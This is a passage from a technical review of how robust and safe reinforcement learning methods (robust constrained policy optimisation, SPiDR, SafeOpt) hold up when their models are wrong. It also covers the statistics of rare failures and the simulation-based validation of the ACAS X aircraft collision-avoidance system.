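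These averages combine mild changes with extreme ones. On two of the cart tasks, the version that was robust for both return and cost had a larger advantage as the parameters moved further from their nominal values. A softer version, which averaged the return over the three simulators instead of taking the worst, had an overshoot of 0.12 but performed less well under the largest changes. On the task with a changed thigh length, the robust policies stayed far below the limit in both the nominal and the test model. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that these policies may have been too cautious.

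### Tests on the worst model in the set

An experiment can also check whether an algorithm's guarantee holds inside the uncertainty set. Sun and colleagues did this with robust constrained policy optimisation. At each update, their algorithm searches the set for the models that are worst for the current policy. It changes the policy to raise the worst-case return, then adjusts it again to meet the constraint, which requires the policy to collect at least a stated amount of a second reward, called utility.

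The experiments used three small tasks, with five runs of each algorithm. In the first, a gambler bets on coin tosses until the balance reaches 0 or 16. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6 in the nominal model, and the uncertainty set contains every model within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1. This set is wide, allowing the probability of heads to range from about 0.38 to 0.80. The second task is to walk along a chain of 40 positions in which one move in ten goes the wrong way, and the third is to cross a frozen lake with holes.

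| Task | Size of the set | Required utility | Algorithms that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | 0.1 | 2.5 | The robust one only |
| Chain | 0.15 | 6 | All three |
| Frozen lake | 0.1 | 0.7 | The robust one only |

One of the two rival algorithms enforced the constraint under the nominal model alone, and the other maximised the worst-case return with no constraint. The scores appear to be worst cases over the uncertainty set, so the changed model was a member of it. The results therefore show that the algorithm solves the problem it was given, and that ignoring model error leads to worse results even inside the set, but they provide no evidence about models outside it.

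A fourth task used a simulated robot that gathers apples while avoiding too many red fruit. When Sun and colleagues added random noise to the environment, the robust policy met its constraint and earned much more reward than two non-robust policies. They don't give the size of the noise, so the test model could have been inside or outside the uncertainty set.

In this task, the evidence for safety comes entirely from the experiment. Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on how far each update can break the constraint, but the limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³. With their discount factor γ = 0.995 and step size of 0.001, the limit allows a shortfall of more than 500,000 units of utility, although no run can collect more than 200.

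In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a grid where every move works as intended, then tested it on a version where moves sometimes go astray. The agent's expected discounted cost for hitting obstacles or the edge had to stay below 0.2. The robust algorithm learned a safer path, while a non-robust one learned the shortest.

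Their uncertainty set limits the Euclidean distance between the nominal and true lists of transition probabilities. If a move slips to one other square with probability p, two entries change by p, so the distance is √2 × p. The set therefore includes a slip probability of 0.1 only if its radius is at least 0.14.

The second test was Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each step on which the car's speed exceeded 0.06 added a cost of 1. When the researchers raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, the robust policy had a much lower cost than the non-robust one. As in the grid test, they ran the experiment three times with different random seeds.

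Mountain Car also shows how much the choice of distance matters. The car's motion has no randomness, so stronger gravity always sends it to a slightly different next state. The total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is then 1, the largest possible, even though the speed changes by at most an extra 0.0005 per step. Unless the algorithm treats nearby states as the same, a set based on transition probabilities excludes this small physical change at any useful radius.

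### Two problems with robust training itself

Even when the true model is in the set, training may miss the best policy or produce one that slightly exceeds the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues enforce their limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the estimated cost is above the limit. Without an uncertainty set, the right multiplier leads to the best achievable return under standard conditions. Ma and colleagues show that this can fail with an uncertainty set when the worst-case model for the return differs from the one for the constraint.

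In Ma and colleagues' example, one state earns return and the other earns an amount that the policy must collect. An action moves the agent from the first state to the second with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent always moves straight back. The return is lowest when this probability is high, while the amount collected is lowest when it is low. Ma and colleagues require an amount of 1 with a discount factor of 0.5, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.22. With an achievable requirement of 0.1, their formulas give a best return of 1.727 by direct search and 1.755 by the Lagrangian method. No single policy can achieve the second figure, but a planner could by choosing randomly between two policies before each run.

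Their own algorithm does not use a penalty weight for the constraint. It works on the constraint whenever the policy breaks it, works on the return otherwise, and keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. Its theorem allows the final policy to miss the requirement by a tolerance that includes a term proportional to the uncertainty set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two members. An earlier version of the theorem lacked this term because of a wrong bound in one lemma, which a public review discussion exposed. This is an ordinary example of the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues want risk estimates to allow for.

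### Simulators that leave something out

As and colleagues tested SPiDR, the method described earlier that penalises disagreement between the training simulators, on six simulated tasks. They designed each test to include something the training simulators lacked. In five tasks, training varied some physical parameters and held others constant, while the test varied both groups. In the sixth, the equations of motion differed between training and test.

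| Task | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|
| Cart swinging up a pole | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Torso length |
| Humanoid | Friction and the strength of the knee motors |
| Running four-legged robot | Torso density, friction and one motor setting |
| Small robot among hazards | Mass and joint damping |
| Race car | Equations of motion, which now include tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour |

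Every test model in this table is outside the training set, except for the rare draw that matches the training value. The race car is the hardest case because its training simulators ignore the interaction between tyre and ground, which no choice of their parameters can reproduce.

On average over five seeds, SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks. A policy trained only on the nominal simulator exceeded the limit in all six, as did one trained with ordinary domain randomization, which uses the same varied simulators without the penalty. As and colleagues also tested RAMU, an earlier robust algorithm, which performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks with walking machines or a pole, but on the race car only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

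Training on a wider range of simulators did not solve the problem. For the simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policy trained with ordinary domain randomization still broke the limit, because varying the throttle parameter more widely doesn't add the missing tyre forces to the simulator.

SPiDR's simulators also lacked tyre forces, but it probably succeeded because its penalty makes the car drive more slowly, which also reduces the effect of the missing forces. If so, it was lucky that caution about the errors represented in the simulators also helped with the one they omitted. If the omitted error had been worse at low speed, the same caution could have increased the cost.

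As and colleagues compared the penalty with the actual difference between training and test costs. The penalty was larger in every task, as their theorem requires, but only barely for the humanoid. On three tasks, they also varied the number of simulators used to measure disagreement. The policy stayed within its limit on all three when they used at least eight.

### Trials on a race car and a quadruped

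As and colleagues then took their policies, trained only in simulation, and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They tested each policy in five trials on the car and ten on the robot.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The cost of a collision increased with the car's kinetic energy. The four-legged robot had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every time step when any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where its legs might strike each other and cause a fall or damage.

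Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines, whereas SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. On the four-legged robot, As and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm and got the same result.

On the four-legged robot, both methods lost a similar amount of return in the move from simulation to reality, so an operator who watched only the return could not have told which policy was breaking its limit. On the car, SPiDR also earned the higher return, because the faster policies from ordinary domain randomization often overshot the goal.

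RAMU did much worse on the four-legged robot than it had in simulation. It followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. As and colleagues think the main reason is that RAMU trained in a single nominal simulator, and they suggest combining RAMU with domain randomization.

They also tried leaving slack in the budget, which the theorems on expected cost support. They trained policies for the real car with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. The tighter budgets reduced the cost on the real car but did not bring it within the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A uniform reduction also requires the same caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

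These trials are the most direct evidence here that a policy can stay within a cost limit on a machine that its simulators model inaccurately. They have two weaknesses as evidence of a guarantee. First, As and colleagues set the penalty weight partly by testing on the real machines. Second, the cost on the four-legged robot counts near misses, in which a joint gets close to its limit. SPiDR had no falls, but the trials didn't otherwise measure how often these near misses lead to falls.

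### One wrong number in safe Bayesian optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for a machine's best setting by trying settings one at a time, and the wrong assumption can be a single number. SafeOpt, described earlier, needs a bound B on the norm of the true safety function. The norm measures the function's size and roughness.

Suppose an engineer tunes a motor's voltage. A safety value below zero means danger, and the first reading, at 50 volts, is exactly 1. SafeOpt judges how much this reading reveals about another voltage from a similarity k, which is 1 at the same voltage and falls with distance r as k = e^(−r²/(2ℓ²)). The length scale ℓ is 10 volts here. After one exact reading y, the predicted safety value is ky, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). SafeOpt accepts a voltage if:

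ky ≥ B√(1 − k²), which is the same as r ≤ ℓ√(ln(1 + y²/B²))

The table shows the result for three values of B when the true norm is 10. The last column gives the lowest safety value that a function with this norm and first reading could have at the furthest accepted voltage.

| Assumed B | Furthest accepted distance | Lowest possible safety value there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 volts | −3.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 volt | 0.005 |
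| 100 | 0.1 volts | 0.9 |

With B = 2, the algorithm may try a very dangerous voltage on its second trial. With B = 100, it is safe, but if the motor's voltage can change only in steps of half a volt, the algorithm can't accept any new setting and stays at 50 volts.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined both errors in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The algorithm tried unsafe settings when its bound B was smaller than the true norm, and it stopped exploring when B was much too large. An engineer therefore can't just choose an enormous B to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that practical versions of SafeOpt often replace the calculated safety margin with a convenient fixed one, which removes the guarantee even if a correct B exists.

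Their alternative, LoSBO, decides what is safe without B, using a limit L on how fast the safety value can change between settings and a limit E on the measurement error. After a reading of y at one setting, LoSBO accepts a setting at distance r from it if y − E − Lr is at least zero. It uses the statistical model only to choose among the accepted settings.

With a reading of 1, an error limit of 0.1 and L = 0.3 per volt, LoSBO accepts voltages up to 3 volts away. Engineers can often judge a rate of change from experience more easily than a norm. But L can also be wrong. If the safety value can fall by 0.5 per volt, it could be as low as 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 at the edge of the accepted range.

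Other methods estimate B from the data. Readings can prove that B is too small, because the true function's norm is at least that of the smoothest function that passes through all of them, but they can't prove that B is large enough. After the single reading of 1, the smoothest function has a norm of only 1, but the true function could have a larger norm because of a deep, narrow dip at a voltage that nobody has tried. An estimated upper bound therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the true function resembles the random functions used to calibrate the estimate. The estimate also depends on the chosen measure of similarity between settings.

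Zhang and colleagues' online conformal method, described earlier, needs neither B nor L, but it corrects its margin only after a violation.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record rules out that value of p at 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that n clean trials leave possible is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

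p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so p is 0.259. Ten trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of trials needed to rule out a given rate p, which is n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials.

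| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The second row covers the ten trials of each policy on the four-legged robot. Training by As and colleagues used five seeds, and 50 trials without a failure over five policies would still be consistent with an average failure rate of 5.8%. At one minute per trial, three million trials would take almost six years of nonstop running. If one of them failed, the engineer would need about 4.7 million in total to support the same limit.

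Small experiments are much better at exposing common failures than rare ones. A policy that fails on 10% of runs has a 99.5% chance of failing at least once in 50. This is why a handful of trials was enough to show that ordinary domain randomization broke its limit on the real machines. The same 50 runs can't separate two policies whose catastrophe probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001, although the first is a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe on any given run. The first has a 95% chance of completing all 50 runs without one, and the second has a 99.95% chance.

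A measured average cost can also miss rare failures. The earlier policy that costs 1,000 on one run in 1,000 and nothing on the rest has an expected cost of 1. Its average over 50 test runs has a 95% chance of being 0, in which case the policy would appear to meet even a budget of 0.5. More seeds would help only if they brought the number of runs into the thousands.

Simulators can supply enough runs. As and colleagues could train for 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At that speed, three million runs of 1,000 steps each would take about 15 hours. Developers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems also rely on very large numbers of simulated encounters. But a simulated test with no failures bounds the failure rate only under the simulator's model, which may leave out hazards such as the wet floor at the loading dock.

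## The record of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Developers optimised a new aircraft collision-avoidance system under one model of how aircraft move, then tested it on encounters from other models. Its rate of near collisions varied enormously between sets of encounters, but it was usually safer than the system it was designed to replace.

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is the successor to TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft. Both are a last line of defence if air traffic control fails, advising the pilot to climb or descend about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a long list of hand-written rules. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table computed by solving a Markov decision process. The US standards body RTCA accepted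 ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018 (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*).

### How the system chooses its advice

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version of the system. The report, ATC-371, came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which led the work. The state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the advisory now in force. Once a second, the system can advise a climb or descent, strengthen or reverse earlier advice, or give no advice.

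In the model, the pilot starts to respond exactly 5 seconds after a first advisory and 3 seconds after a change of advice. When no advisory is guiding an aircraft, its vertical acceleration varies randomly each second, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, called the noise, of 3 ft/s². After 20 seconds, this noise gives the aircraft's altitude a standard deviation of about 155 feet. Noise of 8 ft/s², about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, would raise that to about 410 feet if vertical speed had no limit.

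The rare event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision.

The penalty is 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for a first advisory, 0.009 for strengthening an advisory and 0.01 for reversing one. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of 0.0001. Ignoring the smaller terms, the system issues an advisory if doing so lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. This objective weighs near collisions against alerts but does not limit the probability of a near collision. The developers can vary the penalty for an alert and see in simulation how many near collisions and alerts result.

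Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and finds the optimal action in each of 8.7 million states. The resulting policy reflects the model, including its mistakes. For example, it issues no new advisory in the last 5 seconds before a possible collision, because the pilot in the model could not respond in time. A real pilot who reacts within 3 seconds might benefit from one.

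### The 2011 robustness study

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first simulated a million head-on encounters, using the same model for optimisation and testing. The encounters were designed to be dangerous, and without any advice about 13% would have brought the aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically. The new logic had 3 near collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS. It also alerted in fewer encounters, about 690,000 compared with 994,000.

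They then tested logic optimised for noise of 8 ft/s² at noise levels from 0 to 15 ft/s², in encounters where the aircraft could also move sideways. The near-collision rate rose as the noise increased above 8 ft/s², but it stayed well below that of TCAS at every level. They also kept the test noise at 8 ft/s² and varied the noise assumed in the optimisation. Logic optimised for more noise alerted more often, and near collisions were close to their minimum when the two noise levels matched.

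The hardest test changed the structure of the model by drawing encounters from a statistical model fitted to nine months of radar data. In that model, turn rates and vertical speeds change over time and depend on factors such as the type of aircraft and airspace. The logic's own model leaves out turns and estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed, which can be badly wrong if one of them turns.

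| Logic | Cost of an alert | Near-collision rate | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | not applicable | 0.0113 | 92.9% |
| Optimised for one noise level | 0.01 | 0.000875 | 93.2% |
| Robust to three noise levels | 0.01 | 0.000295 | 96.3% |
| Robust to three noise levels | 0.10 | 0.0029 | 83.1% |

The ordinary logic's lowest near-collision rate at any assumed noise level was 0.000875, or 875 per million encounters. This is almost 300 times the 3 per million in the first test, but the increase cannot be attributed to model error alone, because the two sets of encounters also begin differently. TCAS was not optimised for either set, and its rate also rose about 67-fold, from 169 to 11,300 per million.

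If the new logic's rate had risen by the same factor, it would have been about 200 per million. The actual rate was more than four times that, possibly because of model error. But the estimate is very rough, since it assumes the new encounters were equally hard for both systems. It is also based on only 3 near collisions in the first test, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.6 to 9 per million.

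These rates come from stress tests, not from the airspace, where most flights never have such an encounter. They also depend heavily on which encounters the researchers simulate. In a later chapter of the same report, TCAS has a rate of 154 per million on encounters from the radar-based model, 73 times lower than in the robustness study. TCAS alerted in only about half of those encounters, so the robustness study probably used more dangerous ones.

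Dynamic programming can also test a finished policy under a different model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos calculated the near-collision probability from each of the 8.7 million states in eight seconds, and estimated that simulation would take 17 years. The dangerous region of states grew and its edges blurred as the noise increased. An engineer can therefore quickly check a policy against many alternative models, but only those that someone has thought to include.

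### What the robust version gained

The robust logic guards against an uncertainty set of three models, with noise of 4, 6 and 8 ft/s². In each state s, it minimises the worst expected cost:

J(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over models i of [C(s, a) + the sum over s′ of Tᵢ(s, a, s′)J(s′)]

C is the immediate cost, and Tᵢ gives the transition probabilities of model i. The worst model can change from state to state and from second to second, so the uncertainty set is rectangular.

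Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos again tested noise from 0 to 15 ft/s², well beyond the range in the uncertainty set. The robust logic's near-collision rate varied less with the noise than the ordinary logic's. On the radar-based encounters, the robust logic's rate was about a third of the ordinary logic's. The radar-based model is outside the uncertainty set, and no change in the noise level would bring it in. The robust optimisation therefore did not guarantee this gain, which is an experimental result.

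Per million encounters, the robust logic prevented 580 more near collisions but alerted in about 31,000 more encounters, or roughly 53 extra alerts for each additional near collision avoided. The developers weighted one near collision the same as 100 alerts, so the trade was worthwhile by their own standard.

The penalty for an alert mattered more than the uncertainty set. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 made near collisions about ten times as common, and the robust logic with the higher penalty did worse than the ordinary logic with the lower one.

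### Why the advantage over TCAS survived

Choosing the better action requires less accuracy than estimating its risk. Suppose the model gives a near-collision probability of 2% for a climb and 0.1% for a descent, but the true figures are 20% and 1%. The system still correctly advises a descent, but the risk is ten times what the model predicts.

Regular measurements also limit the damage from a wrong prediction. If the other aircraft does something unexpected, the new logic looks up its next action from the aircraft's new position a second later and can strengthen or reverse its advice. TCAS also updates every second, but it predicts only a single straight path, so it often gives advice early and then has to reverse it. In the first million encounters, TCAS reversed its advice about 197,000 times and the new logic fewer than 10,000 times. The new logic's model was wrong about the radar-based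 encounters, but it allowed for many possible paths.

None of this helps an operator with an absolute limit. Suppose the operator accepts at most 10 near collisions per million encounters. The first test, with 3 per million, would have justified approval, but the rate on the radar-based encounters was 875. The new system exceeds the limit even though TCAS would have had 11,300.

Later tests of ACAS Xa, the version intended for large aircraft, show the same contrast. Lee and colleagues reproduce these results from a 2018 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document:

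| Set of encounters | Number of encounters | TCAS, near collisions per million | ACAS Xa, near collisions per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 218 | 174 |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 436 | 363 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 |

ACAS Xa's rate differs by a factor of more than 100 between the first and last rows, but in all three rows it is lower than TCAS's, by 17% to 54%. This reduction is far smaller than the thirteenfold difference in 2011. The later system also had to meet many operational requirements, and in another set of encounters it issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. Some of the potential safety gain may have been given up to reduce alerts.

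ACAS X can lose its advantage over TCAS where its model leaves something out. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found that ACAS X issued over a third more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. They attributed this to the optimisation model, which did not explicitly include such approaches. The extra alerts were unnecessary, but a different omission could cause the system to miss alerts that are needed.

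### Pilots who respond late or not at all

A second study, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, isolates model error better because it changes only the pilot's behaviour. It uses half a million radar-based encounters and three models of how pilots respond.

In the first model, the pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly 5 seconds and to a change of advice after exactly 3 seconds. In the second, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory begins to do so with probability 1/6 each second, for an average delay of 5 seconds. For a change of advice, the probability is 1/4 and the average delay is 3 seconds, and the pilot follows no advice until responding to the new advice. In the third model, the pilot keeps following the old advice until responding to the new advice. The researchers optimised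 a version of the logic for each model and tested each version under all three.

| Near collisions per million encounters | Fixed delay | Random delay | Random delay, old advice continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a fixed delay | 58 | 140 | 93 |
| Optimised for a random delay | 59 | 72 | 65 |
| Optimised for a random delay, old advice continues | 73 | 79 | 67 |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 |

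The logic optimised for a fixed delay had 142% more near collisions when the delay was random, an increase of 82 per million. Some of this increase occurred because late responses are dangerous whatever delay the system assumes. The logic optimised for random delays still had 72 near collisions per million under those conditions, so about 14 of the extra 82 would have remained with the right model, and the other 68 came from using the wrong one. The logic optimised for random delays also alerted slightly more often, in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%.

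The safer assumption, that delays are random, did little harm when the delay was fixed. The logic optimised for random delays had 59 near collisions per million, compared with 58 for the logic optimised for a fixed delay, a difference well within the sampling error.

General theorems give almost no useful limit on the effect of this change. A model with a fixed delay of 5 seconds assigns zero probability to a delay of 10 seconds, so no finite likelihood-ratio bound exists. The total variation distance between the fixed and random delays for a first advisory is 0.93, so the additive bound allows almost any increase. The actual increase was much smaller, partly because most late responses do not lead to a near collision.

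But in all three models, the pilot eventually follows the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The first pilot descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed, while the second followed TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first pilot was descending and telling the second to climb. Engineers later changed TCAS to handle this situation.

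ACAS X can instead estimate from the aircraft's motion whether the pilot is responding. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that this estimate may become unstable if the pilot model cannot explain what the aircraft does. They also note that their models leave out pilots who do the opposite of what the system advises.

*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, a master's thesis by van Beek (2021) at Delft University of Technology, shows that a test with fixed behaviour can hide such risks. In one set of simulations, a climbing or descending aircraft levelled off 14 feet above or below another on a collision course. With fixed pilot responses and no random sensor errors, both systems prevented every near collision. With random responses and errors, near-collision rates ranged from 0.48% to 1.11% for ACAS Xa and from 0.29% to 1.86% for TCAS II, depending on the altitude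 and geometry. TCAS II had the lower rate in four of the twelve cases.

The thesis also examined slower and less reliable pilots. ACAS Xa's near-collision probability roughly doubled when the average delay doubled or the probability of a response halved. Although ACAS Xa had the lower risk, it was generally more sensitive to such changes than TCAS, so it depended more on its assumptions about pilots.

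### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation is an inefficient way to find failures because most encounters end safely. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to search for failures directly. A search algorithm controls the simulator's random numbers, which determine how the aircraft manoeuvre. It receives a reward for causing a near collision, or a penalty based on the closest distance between the aircraft if it doesn't cause one. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of what happened, so it favours more likely failures.

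In tests on prototypes of ACAS X, the method found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These figures are not failure probabilities, because each search was designed to cause a failure. With the same computing time, random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions.

In some of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilot responded, so the advice sent them back towards each other. Others involved sharp turns or sudden vertical manoeuvres, often in combination. Lee and colleagues judged most of these extremely unlikely in practice. Alerting earlier would prevent some of them but also produce more unnecessary alerts.

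One kind of failure with three aircraft was different because it came from how the systems coordinate. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs to avoid moving in the same direction. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages, it normally stays level and the others go around it. In these failures, all three received conflicting messages and the systems told them all to keep the same vertical speed, so they gained no separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

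Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They searched from 2,700 starting situations, kept the 10 best results of each search, and found 28 such failures. When they searched for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, they found 39. ACAS X was safer overall, but replacing TCAS with it would still cause a near collision in some situations.

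The simulator had perfect sensors, and its pilots always followed an advisory after the fixed delays, so the search could not have found a failure caused by a pilot who took 8 seconds to respond or ignored the advisory. Lee and colleagues also note that such methods generally cannot prove that no failures exist.

### What regulators required

ACAS X had to go through several kinds of review before it could enter service. Katz and colleagues explain that RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish performance standards for such systems after regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers reach a consensus. Aviation authorities then tell manufacturers how to meet the standards and approve the installation on each type of aircraft. They also set training and procedures, including the rule that pilots must give a collision-avoidance advisory priority over an instruction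 from air traffic control.

The developers spent 15 months tuning the system, alternating between simulations and changes to the logic. They also flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of flight tests, always keeping the aircraft safely apart. They used these flights to check the simulators, gather pilots' opinions and expose problems, but could not measure the rate of rare failures from them. A nine-month trial on flights across the United States then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft.

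The main evidence on collision risk therefore came from simulation. The risk ratio, an internationally accepted measure, is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2012 tests by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS. A ratio is less sensitive than an absolute rate to how dangerous the simulated encounters are, because more dangerous encounters tend to raise both probabilities. It still depends on how pilots respond and on whether both aircraft carry the system. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk about 62-fold when both aircraft carry it and respond to its advice, but about 8-fold when only one is equipped.

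### What records of real flights can show

When either system issues an advisory, it broadcasts the details by radio. Regulators and research organisations collect these messages and use them to find faults in the systems, procedures or training. Kochenderfer and colleagues summarise more than four years of US records, in which most TCAS advisories occurred during normal, safe operations. About half came when pilots were deliberately flying 500 feet above or below another aircraft they could see.

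Radar records also show that pilots vary considerably in how quickly and strongly they respond, which is why researchers developed the random-delay models. But Katz and colleagues don't report how often pilots follow advisories, and none of the monitoring results in these accounts includes a collision probability for ACAS X. Even an exact compliance rate would be hard to use in estimating that probability, because most recorded advisories come from safe situations, and pilots who can see that the other aircraft is no threat may ignore advice they would follow in real danger.

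Mid-air collisions are too rare for the accident record to show soon how safe ACAS X is. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transport aircraft worldwide have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours each year. Even if every jet switched to ACAS X tomorrow, it would take about 26 years without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than today's. The rate also depends on everything else that keeps aircraft apart, including air traffic control. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS performed as intended.
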